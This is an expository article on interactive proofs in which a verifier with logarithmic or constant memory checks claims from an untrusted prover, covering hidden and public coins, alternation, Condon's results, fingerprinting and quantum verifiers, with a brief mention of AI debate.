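# Interactive Proofs and Debates with a Memory-Limited Verifier

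## What it means to verify with little memory

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a weak machine, called the verifier, checks a claim by questioning a powerful but untrusted machine, called the prover. Computer scientists study these conversations to find out which problems a limited verifier can solve with help that may be dishonest. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai independently developed a closely related version the same year. Most research since then has limited the verifier's time. A smaller body of work limits its memory, sometimes so tightly that the verifier cannot store a single line of the conversation. Limiting memory has quite different effects from limiting time. Since 2018, some AI safety researchers have used theorems about limited verifiers to argue that a person could judge a debate between AI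 systems about a question the person could not answer alone.

Interactive proofs extend the older idea of a written proof. For many problems, a "yes" answer comes with a short certificate that anyone can check quickly, as a filled-in sudoku grid shows that the puzzle has a solution. An interactive proof adds coin tosses and lets the verifier ask questions. In exchange, the verifier gives up certainty and gathers what Condon, in *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems*, calls statistical evidence.

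### The verifier, its resources and the prover

Every problem here is a yes-or-no question about an input, which is a string of $n$ symbols. For example, the string might describe a road map, and the question might be whether a route leads from one town to another. The prover always argues that the answer is yes.

The verifier is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which runs a fixed program that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Its input is on a read-only tape, which it can scan in both directions any number of times. Anything it stores goes on a separate work tape, and only that tape counts as memory. The tapes are separate because if the input had to share the work tape, no machine could use less memory than the length of its input (Trevisan, 2015, *Notes on Space-Bounded Complexity*).

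A log-space verifier has a work tape of $O(\log n)$ bits. Storing one position in an input of a million symbols takes 20 bits, so a few hundred bits can hold about a dozen positions and counters but are far too few to copy the input. A constant-space verifier has memory that does not grow with the input, so on a long enough input the verifier cannot even store the position it is reading.

Time is a separate resource from memory. A log-space machine without coins has only polynomially many configurations (a configuration is the complete record of the program's state, the work tape and the positions of the reading heads). If it ever returned to an earlier configuration it would loop forever, so if it halts at all, it halts in polynomial time. A machine that tosses coins can return to an earlier configuration and leave it by another route, so it may run for a very long time in very little memory.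 Condon therefore measures time as the expected number of steps and treats a time limit as an optional addition to the memory limit. The number of coin tosses can also be limited.

The verifier and prover communicate through a cell that holds one symbol. The verifier writes a symbol there, and the prover answers with another. Longer messages are sent one symbol at a time, and the verifier loses whatever it does not copy onto its work tape. Formally, the prover is a function that takes the input and all the symbols the verifier has sent so far and returns the next reply. The definition sets no limit on how hard this function is to compute.

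### What counts as a proof

A verifier $V$ and an honest prover $P$ form an interactive proof for a problem, with error $\varepsilon < 1/2$, when two things hold:

1. If the right answer is "yes", $V$ talking to $P$ accepts with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$.
2. If the right answer is "no", then whatever strategy $P^*$ the prover follows, $V$ rejects with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$.

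These conditions are usually called completeness and soundness. Neither assumes that the prover is honest. Completeness requires that at least one prover strategy convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, while soundness requires that every strategy fail with high probability when the claim is false. The exact error hardly matters, because repeating the conversation and taking a majority vote reduces it. Condon takes $\varepsilon = 1/4$, while Le Gall, Liu and colleagues use the equally common pair of 2/3 and 1/3 in *Space-Bounded Quantum Interactive Proof Systems*.

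The second requirement also has a weaker variant, and what a verifier with little memory can check depends greatly on which one it uses. Under strong acceptance, the version above, the verifier must reject false claims. Under weak acceptance, it only has to keep the probability of accepting them to at most $\varepsilon$, and it may run forever instead of rejecting. A verifier with a time limit can turn weak acceptance into strong acceptance by counting its steps and rejecting when it reaches the limit. But a log-space counter can only count polynomially many steps, and some memory-limited protocols need to run much longer. Condon reports that she and Richard Lipton showed in 1989 that, with weak acceptance, even a constant-space verifier can handle every problem for which some program eventually confirms each "yes", including problems that no program can fully decide.

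Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff let the verifier hide its random bits from the prover (private coins). In Babai's version, which he named Arthur–Merlin games, the verifier shows the prover each toss as it happens (public coins). Suppose the prover sends a long message with one false symbol somewhere among $m$ places, and the verifier has room to check just one place. If the verifier picks the place at random and in secret, it catches the error with probability $1/m$, and over many repetitions it will almost surely catch a prover who keeps cheating. If the prover can see the pick, it puts the false symbol somewhere else every time. With public coins, the prover can also work out the verifier's entire configuration from the tosses. The choice between private and public coins greatly affects which problems have interactive proofs when the verifier has little memory, although Goldwasser and Michael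 Sipser proved that it makes no difference for polynomial-time verifiers.

### The classes of problems

Researchers measure what an arrangement of verifier and provers can do by comparing it with a standard series of problem classes. Each class in the table contains the one above it.

| Class | What the class allows | An example |
|---|---|---|
| NL | logarithmic memory, with guessing | Does a path lead from one point of a directed graph to another? |
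| P | polynomial time | Can everyone in a group pair off with someone compatible? |
| NP | polynomial time to check a short certificate | Do some true/false values for its variables make a given logical formula true? |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory | Is a formula true when its variables carry alternating "for every" and "there exists"? |
| EXP | exponential time, $2^{\text{poly}(n)}$ | Who wins, under best play, in certain two-person combinatorial games? |
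| NEXP | exponential time to check an exponentially long certificate | A small circuit describes an enormous graph: do three colours suffice to keep neighbours apart? |
| Recursive | any program that always halts | Is a given statement about the addition of whole numbers true? |
| Recursively enumerable | any program that halts on every "yes" | Does a given program ever stop? |

Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability, the NP example, is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

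Some of the classes in the table are proven to be strictly larger than others. *A Short History of Computational Complexity* (Fortnow and Homer, 2002) traces these separations to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who showed in 1965 that a large enough increase in time or memory always lets a machine solve new problems. This implies that P is strictly smaller than EXP and NL is strictly smaller than PSPACE. A harder version of the argument, for machines that guess, shows that NP is strictly smaller than NEXP. The same kind of reasoning shows that NEXP is strictly smaller than the class of recursive problems. The halting problem, the last entry in the table, is recursively enumerable but not recursive.

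Nobody has proved that any two neighbouring classes from NL up to NEXP are different. Since P differs from EXP, at least one of the steps P to NP, NP to PSPACE and PSPACE to EXP must be strict, but no one knows which. Most researchers expect all three to be. In 2025, Le Gall and colleagues still had to attach the condition "unless P = NP" to one of their separations. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between interactive proofs. An arrangement that decides everything in EXP is certainly stronger than one that decides exactly P, but it is only a conjecture, though a very plausible one, that an arrangement that decides PSPACE is stronger too.

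### Alternation: two players and a referee

The proofs of many theorems about small verifiers use a machine that tosses no coins and whose computation is a game between two players. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer defined this machine in *Alternation* (1981). In some configurations its program allows several next steps, and one of the players chooses among them. A player who wants the machine to accept chooses in existential configurations, and an opponent who wants it not to accept chooses in universal ones. The machine accepts the input if the first player can force acceptance in finitely many moves, whatever the opponent does. Without universal configurations, it is an ordinary nondeterministic machine, the kind used to define NP and NL.

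With no limit on resources, alternating machines accept exactly the recursively enumerable problems. With limits, three equalities hold:

- alternation in logarithmic memory gives P;
- alternation in polynomial time gives PSPACE;
- alternation in polynomial memory gives EXP.

The same argument covers both memory bounds. If the machine uses $S$ bits of memory, with $S$ at least $\log n$, the game has at most $2^{O(S)}$ configurations. An ordinary program can list them all and mark the accepting ones as wins for the first player. It then goes through the list repeatedly, marking an existential configuration if at least one of its successors is marked and a universal configuration if all of its successors are. Every pass except the last adds a mark, so the program finishes in time $2^{O(S)}$, which is polynomial when $S$ is logarithmic and exponential when $S$ is polynomial.

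In the other direction, a referee with little memory has to determine what an ordinary program does in $T$ steps. The program's run can be written as a grid with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. Each entry depends only on a few nearby entries in the row before it (four, in the encoding that Chandra and colleagues use). The first player claims that the entry at row $t$ and column $j$ shows the program accepting, and names the four earlier entries that produce it. The referee checks that those four would produce it, and the opponent chooses one of them to contest. The players repeat this one row further back each time until they reach the starting row, which is the input, and the referee checks the contested entry against it. If the original claim is false, at least one of the named entries is false at every stage, so the opponent can keep contesting a false entry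 until the referee finds the error in the starting row. The referee only has to remember $t$, $j$ and a few symbols at a time, which takes $O(\log T)$ bits.

The proof for polynomial time is different. An ordinary program can find the winner of a game of $T$ moves by exploring one branch at a time. It stores only the current branch, so memory proportional to $T$ is enough. Conversely, take a program with $S$ bits of memory, where $S$ is now at least $n$. It may run for $2^{O(S)}$ steps, far too many for the referee to follow. The first player claims that the program gets from its starting configuration to an accepting one, and names the configuration halfway. The opponent picks which half to contest. After $O(S)$ such halvings, a single step is left, which the referee can check directly. Writing down each configuration takes about $S$ moves, so the whole game takes $O(S^2)$ moves.

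### The yardsticks for polynomial-time verifiers

When the verifier's only limit is polynomial time, the problems with one-prover interactive proofs form the class IP, which equals PSPACE. Adi Shamir proved this in 1990, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Their main tool was the sum-check protocol, which checks an enormous sum by evaluating polynomials at random points. It is easier to see that PSPACE is an upper limit, at least for public coins, because a program with polynomial memory can explore every possible conversation, averaging wherever the verifier tosses a coin and taking the maximum wherever the prover replies.

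Alternating polynomial time also equals PSPACE. So a verifier with coin flips and one untrusted prover can check exactly as much as a referee between two perfect players, with random questions replacing the opponent's moves.

A verifier may also question several provers who cannot communicate with each other. Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced this version in 1988. For polynomial-time verifiers, the resulting class, MIP, equals NEXP, and two provers are enough. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved the harder direction, that every problem in NEXP has such a proof. A single prover gives PSPACE, and nobody has shown that PSPACE and NEXP differ, so it is still open whether a second prover adds power.

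### Reading a certificate once, or more than once

A polynomial-time verifier can save every message it receives, so, as Le Gall and colleagues point out, it makes no difference whether messages stay available or vanish once read. A log-space verifier cannot save them all, and the difference matters even without coins or questions. Suppose the prover gives a single certificate of polynomial length to a verifier with logarithmic memory and no coins. Guruswami (2007), in *Problem Set #3*, asks students to prove that this verifier decides exactly NP if it can move back and forth over the certificate, and exactly NL if it can read the certificate only once, from left to right.

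Satisfiability shows why. Take the formula

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". The certificate 101 sets $x_1$ and $x_3$ to true and $x_2$ to false. A verifier that can re-read takes the brackets one at a time. For the first it looks up $x_1$, finds it true and moves on; for the second it looks up $x_1$ again and then $x_3$; for the last it looks up $x_2$. All it has to remember is which bracket it has reached and which variable it is looking for, and that stays true with a million variables. The method extends to the rest of NP because a log-space computation can translate any NP problem into satisfiability, and the verifier can recompute each piece of the formula when it needs it. Nor can such a verifier go beyond NP. It has only polynomially many configurations, so it finishes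 in polynomial time, and its certificate is an ordinary NP certificate.

If the verifier can read the certificate only once, the value of $x_1$ has already passed when it reaches the second bracket. For a long formula, it would have to store the value of nearly every variable. The prover could help by repeating the values in the order the formula uses them: first $x_1$ and $x_2$, then $x_1$ and $x_3$, then $x_2$ and $x_3$. The verifier can then easily check each bracket as its values arrive. But a dishonest prover can declare $x_1$ true in the first bracket and false in the second, and the verifier can't detect the contradiction because it has no record of the earlier value.

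A verifier can check some certificates in a single reading. To show that a path exists in a graph, the prover lists its points in order, and the verifier stores only the current point, checks that an edge leads to the next one, and moves on. Lecture slides from TUM, the technical university in Munich, give the general argument. A guessing machine can guess the certificate one symbol at a time, just as the verifier is about to read it, without storing it. Conversely, the guesses of an NL machine, written out in order, form a certificate that can be checked in one pass.

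The two answers are far apart if the usual conjectures hold, since NL lies inside P. But a one-pass log-space verifier can verify all of NP if it can toss $O(\log n)$ coins, a result Le Gall and colleagues credit to Lipton. The coins let it test whether the prover's scattered statements about $x_1$ agree without storing any of them. The distinction between one-pass and re-readable transcripts comes up again for debates, where the transcript contains both sides' arguments.

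## One prover, hidden coins, logarithmic memory

A log-space verifier can check a program's run even though it cannot store even one of the run's configurations. The prover sends all the configurations in order, and the verifier follows only one memory cell, unknown to the prover, from each configuration to the next. Most of Condon's results on log-space verifiers with hidden coins rely on this spot check. How powerful the check is depends on how long the verifier may run, how many coins it may toss and whether the verifier tells the prover anything.

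### Checking one hidden cell

Every problem in NP has a program that checks its certificates in polynomial time. The program's first configuration holds the input followed by a certificate, and each later configuration follows from the previous one in a single step. The prover chooses a certificate, runs the program and sends the configurations in order, symbol by symbol. If each configuration has 1,024 cells, the verifier tosses ten coins before the first symbol arrives to choose a position $j$ from 1 to 1,024, which it keeps secret.

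As the verifier reads a configuration, it counts the cells and stores the symbols at $j-1$, $j$ and $j+1$. These three symbols determine what cell $j$ must hold one step later. For example, if the program's head was on none of them, cell $j$ must stay the same. When the verifier reaches cell $j$ in the next configuration, it compares the symbol there with the expected one. It also checks the start of the first configuration against its own input tape, and checks that the last configuration is accepting. The verifier needs memory for a 10-bit index, a 10-bit cell counter, a step counter and a few symbols.

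If the right answer is "no", no certificate makes the program accept, so any run that ends in acceptance must contain at least one cell that doesn't follow from the previous configuration. The verifier has probability at least 1/1,024 of watching that cell. To catch cheating more reliably, the verifier asks for the whole run repeatedly, picking a new $j$ each time. A prover who cheats every time survives $t$ passes with probability at most $(1-1/1024)^t$, which falls to 1/1,000 after about 7,070 passes. An honest prover sends the same correct run each time and always passes. The number of cells and the number of passes both grow polynomially with input length.

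A prover who could see $j$ would keep that cell and its neighbours correct and cheat elsewhere on every pass. The verifier can't choose $j$ after the run either, because it doesn't have the memory to store the run. With visible coins, a log-space verifier can decide only the problems in P.

### A prover who only talks

In this protocol the verifier sends the prover only requests for the next symbol. Condon calls such proofs one-way and shows that, when the verifier has logarithmic memory and polynomial time, they exist for exactly the languages in NP. The spot check shows that every language in NP has such a proof. Proving the converse requires a way to calculate how likely the verifier is to accept a given message.

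Fix an input of length $n$, and let $m$ be the number of configurations in which the verifier can be waiting for a symbol. Since the verifier has $O(\log n)$ bits of memory, $m$ is polynomial in $n$. Suppose the prover's alphabet is $\{a,b\}$. Let $A$ be the $m \times m$ matrix whose $(s,t)$ entry is the probability that a verifier waiting in configuration $s$ will next be waiting in configuration $t$ after receiving $a$. Define $B$ in the same way for the symbol $b$. An ordinary program can compute both matrices in polynomial time.

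If the verifier sends no messages, the prover's strategy is a string of $a$'s and $b$'s. Multiplying the corresponding matrices in order gives the probability that the verifier accepts that string. The string has polynomial length because the verifier runs in polynomial time, so it can serve as an NP certificate, which a program checks by multiplying the matrices and testing whether the result is above 1/2. This argument fails when the verifier sends messages, because the prover's replies may then depend on all the messages it has received, and writing out a full strategy can take exponentially many symbols.

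### Conversation in polynomial time

Letting the verifier and prover converse raises the class from NP to PSPACE. Condon and, independently, John Rompel proved that a log-space verifier with polynomial time and hidden coins can check exactly what an ordinary polynomial-time verifier can. One direction is immediate, since a log-space verifier with a polynomial time limit is a polynomial-time verifier. For the other direction, the log-space verifier makes the prover do the ordinary verifier's calculations and spot-checks them.

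The proof starts from Shamir's theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026) gives a form of the theorem in which the ordinary verifier $V$ sends only random bits. $V$ always accepts a true claim from the honest prover and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. $V$ can defer all other computation until the conversation ends, then run a polynomial-time program on the input and the transcript. A log-space verifier $W$ can imitate $V$ as follows.

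1. $W$ secretly picks a position $j$ in the configurations of $V$'s final program.
2. $W$ plays $V$'s part in the conversation, tossing $V$'s coins and sending them to the prover. It forgets the coins and the replies as they go by, with one exception. If cell $j$ of the program's first configuration is supposed to hold a symbol of the transcript, $W$ keeps that symbol.
3. The prover sends the run of $V$'s program on the transcript. $W$ checks cell $j$ from step to step, and also checks cell $j$ of the first configuration against the symbol it kept.
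4. $W$ starts again with a new conversation and a new $j$, and rejects at the first failure.

Step 2 is needed because the prover could otherwise run the program correctly on a transcript of a conversation that never took place.

Suppose the claim is false and the configurations again have 1,024 cells. With probability at least 2/3, $V$ would reject the true transcript. The prover must then either admit this or falsify a cell, and $W$ catches a falsified cell with probability at least 1/1,024. So the prover passes a round with probability at most $1 - 1/1536$, and about 10,600 rounds reduce the error to 1/1,000. This repetition relies on $V$ never rejecting an honest prover. If $V$ did so even once in a hundred conversations, an honest prover would almost certainly fail at least one of the 10,600 rounds.

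Polynomial-time verifiers thus lose no power when their memory shrinks from polynomial to logarithmic, provided they can hide information from the prover. The hidden information can be very small, since $W$ announces every coin it tosses on $V$'s behalf and hides only $j$.

### Only a few coins

$W$ tosses a polynomial number of coins. Condon and Richard Ladner showed that if the verifier may toss only $O(\log n)$ coins, the class drops back to NP, whether or not the verifier sends messages to the prover.

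Such a verifier can't go beyond NP because it has only polynomially many possible runs with a given prover. We can assume it tosses all its $c\log n$ coins at the start, giving only $n^c$ outcomes. After that it is a deterministic log-space machine, so if it halts, it does so in polynomial time. Every question it could ask the prover, together with the prover's answer, therefore fits in a table of polynomial size. This table is an NP certificate, because a program can run the verifier on all $n^c$ outcomes, look up the replies and count how often it accepts.

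Reaching all of NP takes a new method, since 7,070 passes with ten coins each would use over 70,000 tosses. Condon and Ladner used a test by Lipton that compares two long lists by means of short random fingerprints. Le Gall and colleagues describe a version for satisfiability. Take the formula from the previous section,

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3),$$

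with $x_1$ and $x_3$ true and $x_2$ false. The prover states the value of every variable in every bracket, and does so twice, in two different orders:

| Order | The prover's statements |
|---|---|
| By variable | $x_1$ true in bracket 1, $x_1$ true in bracket 2; $x_2$ false in 1, $x_2$ false in 3; $x_3$ true in 2, $x_3$ true in 3 |
| By bracket | $x_1$ true in bracket 1, $x_2$ false in 1; $x_1$ true in 2, $x_3$ true in 2; $x_2$ false in 3, $x_3$ true in 3 |

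The first list groups the statements about each variable together, so the verifier can detect a contradiction by remembering one statement at a time. In the second list, it can check that the values make each bracket true. These checks are useful only if both lists contain the same statements, but the verifier can't store either list to compare them.

So the verifier computes a fingerprint of each list. It codes every statement as a number, for instance 111 for "$x_1$ in bracket 1 is true" and 210 for "$x_2$ in bracket 1 is false". Ten hidden coins give a number $r$ from 0 to 1,023. As each statement with code $q$ arrives, the verifier multiplies a running product by $r+q$ and keeps only the remainder after division by the prime 1,031. Two lists of the same six statements give the same product, whatever order the statements arrive in. If the statements differ, the products are two different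 polynomials in $r$ of degree six with the same leading term, so they can agree for at most five values of $r$. If the prover doesn't know $r$, different lists therefore pass the check with probability at most 5/1,024. Longer formulas need larger primes, but the prime, the product and the coins still take only $O(\log n)$ bits.

### Unlimited time

Without a time limit, a verifier can repeat a test until even an extraordinarily unlikely event happens. Condon and, independently, Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer used this to show that log-space verifiers with hidden coins can check every problem in EXP. (Condon's theorem gives the bound as time $2^{\text{poly}(n)}$; one sentence in her proof misprints it as doubly exponential.)

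The protocol uses the two-player games that define alternation. When a machine with polynomial memory referees them, these games decide exactly EXP. The prover acts as the first player and sends a complete play of the game, configuration by configuration. The verifier chooses the opponent's moves by tossing coins and tells the prover each result. It also spot-checks every step, choosing a new hidden position for each configuration. It rejects if a check fails or the prover loses the play, and otherwise asks for another play.

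An opponent that moves at random is very weak. If the claim is false, the opponent has a winning strategy, but random moves may have to match it every time. Suppose a play has 1,000 configurations of 1,024 cells, with at most two choices at each move. The random moves all follow the winning strategy with probability at least $2^{-1000}$. The prover then has to lose or cheat, and the spot check catches a cheat with probability at least $2^{-10}$. A single play may therefore expose a false claim with probability only $2^{-1010}$. In the actual proof, plays are exponentially long and the verifier needs doubly exponentially many of them, so counting them would take exponentially many bits.

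The verifier gets around this by using coins to decide when to stop. During each play it tosses, say, 20 further hidden coins for every configuration and remembers only whether any of them has come up tails. This takes one bit, whereas a counter would take about 20,000. If none has come up tails by the end of the play, the verifier stops and accepts. For a full play the chance of this is $2^{-20000}$, so the verifier will almost certainly expose a false claim long before it stops. If the claim is true, an honest prover wins every play and the verifier eventually accepts.

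Two ways of cheating remain. The prover could cut its plays short, so that fewer coins have to come up heads. But the game's configurations include a step count, so a short play must contain a false step. The verifier catches this with probability at least $2^{-10}$ and stops with probability at most $2^{-20}$. It tosses many coins for each configuration, rather than one, to keep the second probability below the first. The prover could also make a single play last forever, but it would then have to falsify infinitely many steps. Since the hidden position changes each time, the verifier eventually catches it with probability 1.

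P is strictly smaller than EXP, so hidden coins provably increase what a log-space verifier with unlimited time can check. But the verifier's expected running time is then doubly exponential in the input length.

### How far unlimited time can go

Nobody knows whether such verifiers can decide any problem outside EXP. Condon and Lipton gave the best general upper bound in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (2005), after first announcing it in 1989. They showed that every problem these verifiers can decide lies in alternating time $2^{2^{\text{poly}(n)}}$. Alternating machines with a time limit of $T$ are about as powerful as ordinary machines with memory polynomial in $T$, so this bound is equivalent to doubly exponential memory.

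The main step is to show that a verifier which halts on false claims must do so reasonably soon. The argument is simplest when the prover sends symbols but receives none, and the verifier always halts eventually. After each symbol, consider the set of waiting configurations the verifier might be in. There are $m$ such configurations, so there are at most $2^m$ sets, and some set must occur twice over a stretch of $2^m$ symbols. If the verifier had no chance of halting during the stretch, the prover could repeat the symbols between the two occurrences forever and the verifier would never halt. So every stretch of $2^m$ symbols gives the verifier some chance of halting. This chance is at least about $2^{-m2^m}$, because the nonzero entries of $A$ and $B$ are at least about $2^{-m}$. With $m$ polynomial in $n$, the verifier has very probably halted after $2^{2^{\text{poly}(n)}}$ steps.

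Condon and Lipton extend this to interactive provers by replacing the string of symbols with an infinite tree of possible replies. They also extend it to verifiers that halt only with high probability. Once the conversation has a time limit, an alternating machine can decide whether some prover would succeed.

A better bound on halting times wouldn't lower this ceiling, because some verifiers do run that long. In one of Condon and Lipton's examples, the prover repeatedly recites the numbers from 1 to $2^n$ while the verifier tosses a coin for each number and spot-checks the counting. The verifier stops only after a round in which every toss is heads, which takes about $2^{2^n}$ rounds.

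Condon listed the gap between the two bounds as an open problem in her survey of the early 1990s. Yakaryılmaz (2012), in *Turing-equivalent automata using a fixed-size quantum memory*, narrowed it for verifiers that accept every true claim with probability 1, lowering the upper bound to doubly exponential time. The protocol for EXP uses such a verifier, so the gap in this case is at most that between exponential and doubly exponential time. For verifiers that may occasionally reject a true claim, Yakaryılmaz lists the old bounds unchanged, and there seems to have been no improvement since.

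All the protocols known to Condon repeat an exponentially long routine a doubly exponential number of times. She suggests that a protocol that works differently might decide problems outside EXP. A proof that every log-space protocol can be put into this repetitive form would instead lower the upper bound.

### The max word problem

The matrices $A$ and $B$ also give rise to a problem that has nothing to do with provers. In the max word problem for matrices, the input is a finite set $S$ of $m \times m$ matrices, two vectors $v$ and $w$, a length $k$ and a threshold $c$. The question is whether some sequence of $k$ matrices from $S$, with repeats allowed, satisfies

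$$v M_1 M_2 \cdots M_k w^T > c.$$

For a small case, take $v=(1,0)$, $w=(0,1)$, $k=2$ and the matrices

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sequence $AA$ gives 0, $BA$ gives 1/2, $BB$ gives 3/4 and $AB$ gives 1. It's easy to try all four here, but two matrices form $2^k$ sequences of length $k$.

Condon proved that the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because one can check a proposed sequence by multiplying it out. It is NP-hard because one can convert a one-way proof into an instance of the problem, in which the sequence is the prover's message and the product is the probability that the verifier accepts.

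The same translation shows that even a rough estimate of the largest product is hard to find. Repeating a one-way proof pushes the acceptance probability as close to 1 as desired for true claims and as close to 0 for false ones. Suppose a fast program could always find the largest product to within a factor of 10. Applied to a proof with error 1/1,000, it could distinguish a maximum above 0.999 from one below 0.001, and so solve the original NP problem. The same argument works for any other constant factor, so no such program exists unless P = NP.

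Condon believed this was the first use of interactive proofs to show that an NP-complete problem is hard to approximate. Better-known results soon followed, including one on finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a graph. Her theorem also applies to probabilistic finite automata, which read an input once from left to right using coin tosses and a fixed amount of memory. Unless P = NP, no fast program can approximate the highest probability with which such an automaton accepts a string of a given length. A version of the max word problem in which two opponents take turns choosing the matrices belongs to the theory of debates.

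### Quantum verifiers

Le Gall and colleagues extended the few-coin theorem to quantum machines in 2025. Their verifier works with $O(\log n)$ qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and exchanges messages of $O(\log n)$ qubits with a prover of unlimited power. They define two models that differ in when the verifier may measure qubits. Measuring a qubit yields an ordinary bit but destroys quantum information, so the verifier cannot undo it. In QIPL, the verifier may make $O(\log n)$ measurements in each turn. In QIP$_\text{U}$L, it uses only reversible operations until it measures once, at the end.

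With polynomially many messages, QIPL contains NP, while the reversible model, QIP$_\text{U}$L, is contained in P. The reversible model is therefore strictly weaker unless P = NP.

To show that QIPL contains NP, Le Gall and colleagues adapt the protocol with two lists. The verifier measures each message as it arrives, which forces the prover to send ordinary symbols. But this verifier can't erase statements it has finished with, so it sends them back to the prover and keeps only what it needs for the next comparison and the fingerprints.

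They prove that the class is exactly NP only under an extra condition. On every true claim, the prover must have a strategy for which a single sequence of measurement results accounts for the full acceptance probability that completeness requires. The protocol with two lists meets this condition. For the converse, an NP certificate can list the measurement results and the quantum states after each of the prover's moves. Because there are so few qubits, these states are matrices of polynomial size, and a program can check that each follows legally from the one before.

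In October 2024, Le Gall and colleagues built this condition into the definition of QIPL and announced that QIPL equals NP. The published version separates the condition from the definition and credits Dorian Rudolph with finding a gap in an earlier argument about the unrestricted class. QIPL without the condition is now known only to lie between NP and PSPACE.

A verifier that never measures is weaker because its conversations can be shortened. The prover first sends the state that the verifier's memory and the message would be in halfway through the conversation. The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to continue from there to the end or run backwards to check that it reaches the correct starting state. This halves the number of messages. After $O(\log n)$ halvings, only three messages are left, and a polynomial-time program can calculate the highest probability with which any prover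 could make the verifier accept. A verifier that has taken measurements can't run the conversation backwards, so the method fails for QIPL.

Quantum memory can replace the secret position. Yakaryılmaz gives a log-space verifier a quantum register of fixed size and makes every measurement result public. As the prover sends a configuration, the verifier encodes two numbers in the register, one for the configuration that should come next and one for the configuration that actually arrives, and then subtracts them. If the numbers are equal, they cancel and the verifier never rejects at that step, but if they differ, the remainder gives it a chance of rejecting. The subtraction covers the whole configuration, so the prover has no unchecked cell to exploit. With unlimited time, this verifier can check everything in EXP, which a log-space verifier with ordinary public coins cannot do.

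## One prover, visible coins, logarithmic memory

A prover who sees every coin toss always knows the verifier's configuration, so the verifier can no longer hide which cell it is checking. Condon proved that a log-space verifier with public coins and no time limit can check exactly the problems in P. Her protocol takes exponential time, and nobody showed that polynomial time is enough until nearly two decades later.

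### Why the verifier stays within P

The rest of a conversation depends only on the verifier's current configuration, its future coin tosses and the prover's future replies. The prover therefore gains nothing from remembering how the verifier reached a configuration, and some best strategy is a table with one reply for each configuration. The table has polynomial size because a log-space verifier has only polynomially many configurations. It could serve as an NP certificate, because once the replies are fixed, only the coin tosses are left undetermined, and a program can find the probability of acceptance by solving linear equations. A proof that the problem is in P needs a polynomial-time program that finds the best table by itself, and there may be exponentially many tables to choose from.

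Mathematicians call a system like this, in which one party's choices mix with chance, a Markov decision process. Let $p(i)$ be the highest probability of acceptance that any prover can achieve from configuration $i$. It is 1 if $i$ is accepting and 0 if $i$ is rejecting. If $i$ leads to configurations $j$ and $k$, then

$$p(i)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\big(p(j)+p(k)\big) & \text{if the verifier tosses a coin in } i,\\[2pt] \max\{p(j),\,p(k)\} & \text{if the prover replies in } i.\end{cases}$$

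Take a verifier with five configurations, two of which are "accept" and "reject". In configuration 1, the prover's reply sends it to 2 or 3. In configuration 2, a coin toss leads to acceptance or to 3. In configuration 3, a coin toss leads back to 1 or to rejection. The equations are

$$p(1)=\max\{p(2),p(3)\},\qquad p(2)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,p(3),\qquad p(3)=\tfrac12\,p(1).$$

A program can't solve these by working backwards from the end, because configurations 1, 2 and 3 form a loop. Condon's proof turns the equations into a linear program, which asks for the smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. Here, the program minimises $p(1)+p(2)+p(3)$ subject to

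$$p(1)\ge p(2),\quad p(1)\ge p(3),\quad p(2)\ge \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,p(3),\quad p(3)\ge\tfrac12\,p(1).$$

Chaining the constraints gives $p(3)\ge\frac12p(1)\ge\frac12p(2)\ge\frac14+\frac14p(3)$, so $p(3)$ is at least 1/3. That forces $p(2)$ and $p(1)$ to be at least 2/3. The values 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 meet every constraint, so they are the minimum, and they also solve the original equations. The prover's best reply is to send the verifier to configuration 2. Since $p(1)$ is above 1/2, the program answers "yes". (A real verifier with error 1/4 would give a value above 3/4 or below 1/4.)

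Cyrus Derman showed that this conversion works for every such process that is certain to halt, and Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that a program can solve linear programs in polynomial time. Halting matters because a configuration that only leads back to itself gives the equation $p=p$, which every number satisfies. Condon therefore has the verifier toss a polynomial number of extra coins after each step and reject if they all come up heads. The verifier then halts with probability 1, and with enough extra coins its probability of accepting hardly changes.

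### Checking every problem in P

For the other direction, Condon uses the two-player games that define alternation. With a log-space referee, these games decide exactly the languages in P. The prover plays as the first player, and the verifier tosses coins to choose the opponent's moves. The verifier can follow the game without spot checks because its configurations fit in the verifier's memory.

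As in the protocol for EXP, the verifier plays weakly because its moves are random, so it has to replay the game many times and use coin tosses to decide when to stop. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 moves, with at most two choices per move. After each play that the prover wins, the verifier tosses 1,010 coins and accepts if all are heads. If the claim is false, each play exposes the prover with probability at least $2^{-1000}$ and leads to acceptance with probability at most $2^{-1010}$, so the verifier wrongly accepts with probability below 1/1,000. Counting to 1,010 takes ten bits. The prover may see all these tosses, since it can't influence them.

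Verifying a true claim takes about $2^{1010}$ plays. In general, the game has polynomially many moves, so the expected time is exponential, rather than doubly exponential as in the protocol for EXP.

### Shallow circuits in polynomial time

A verifier that must finish in polynomial time can't wait for such unlikely events, but it can still use random moves if the game is short enough. Fortnow (1989), in *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems*, gave the first substantial result of this kind, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *Delegating Computation*, credit to him and Michael Sipser. The result covers LOGCFL, a class between NL and P. This class contains the problems that a log-space computation can translate into recognising a context-free language, such as the set of strings whose brackets are properly nested.

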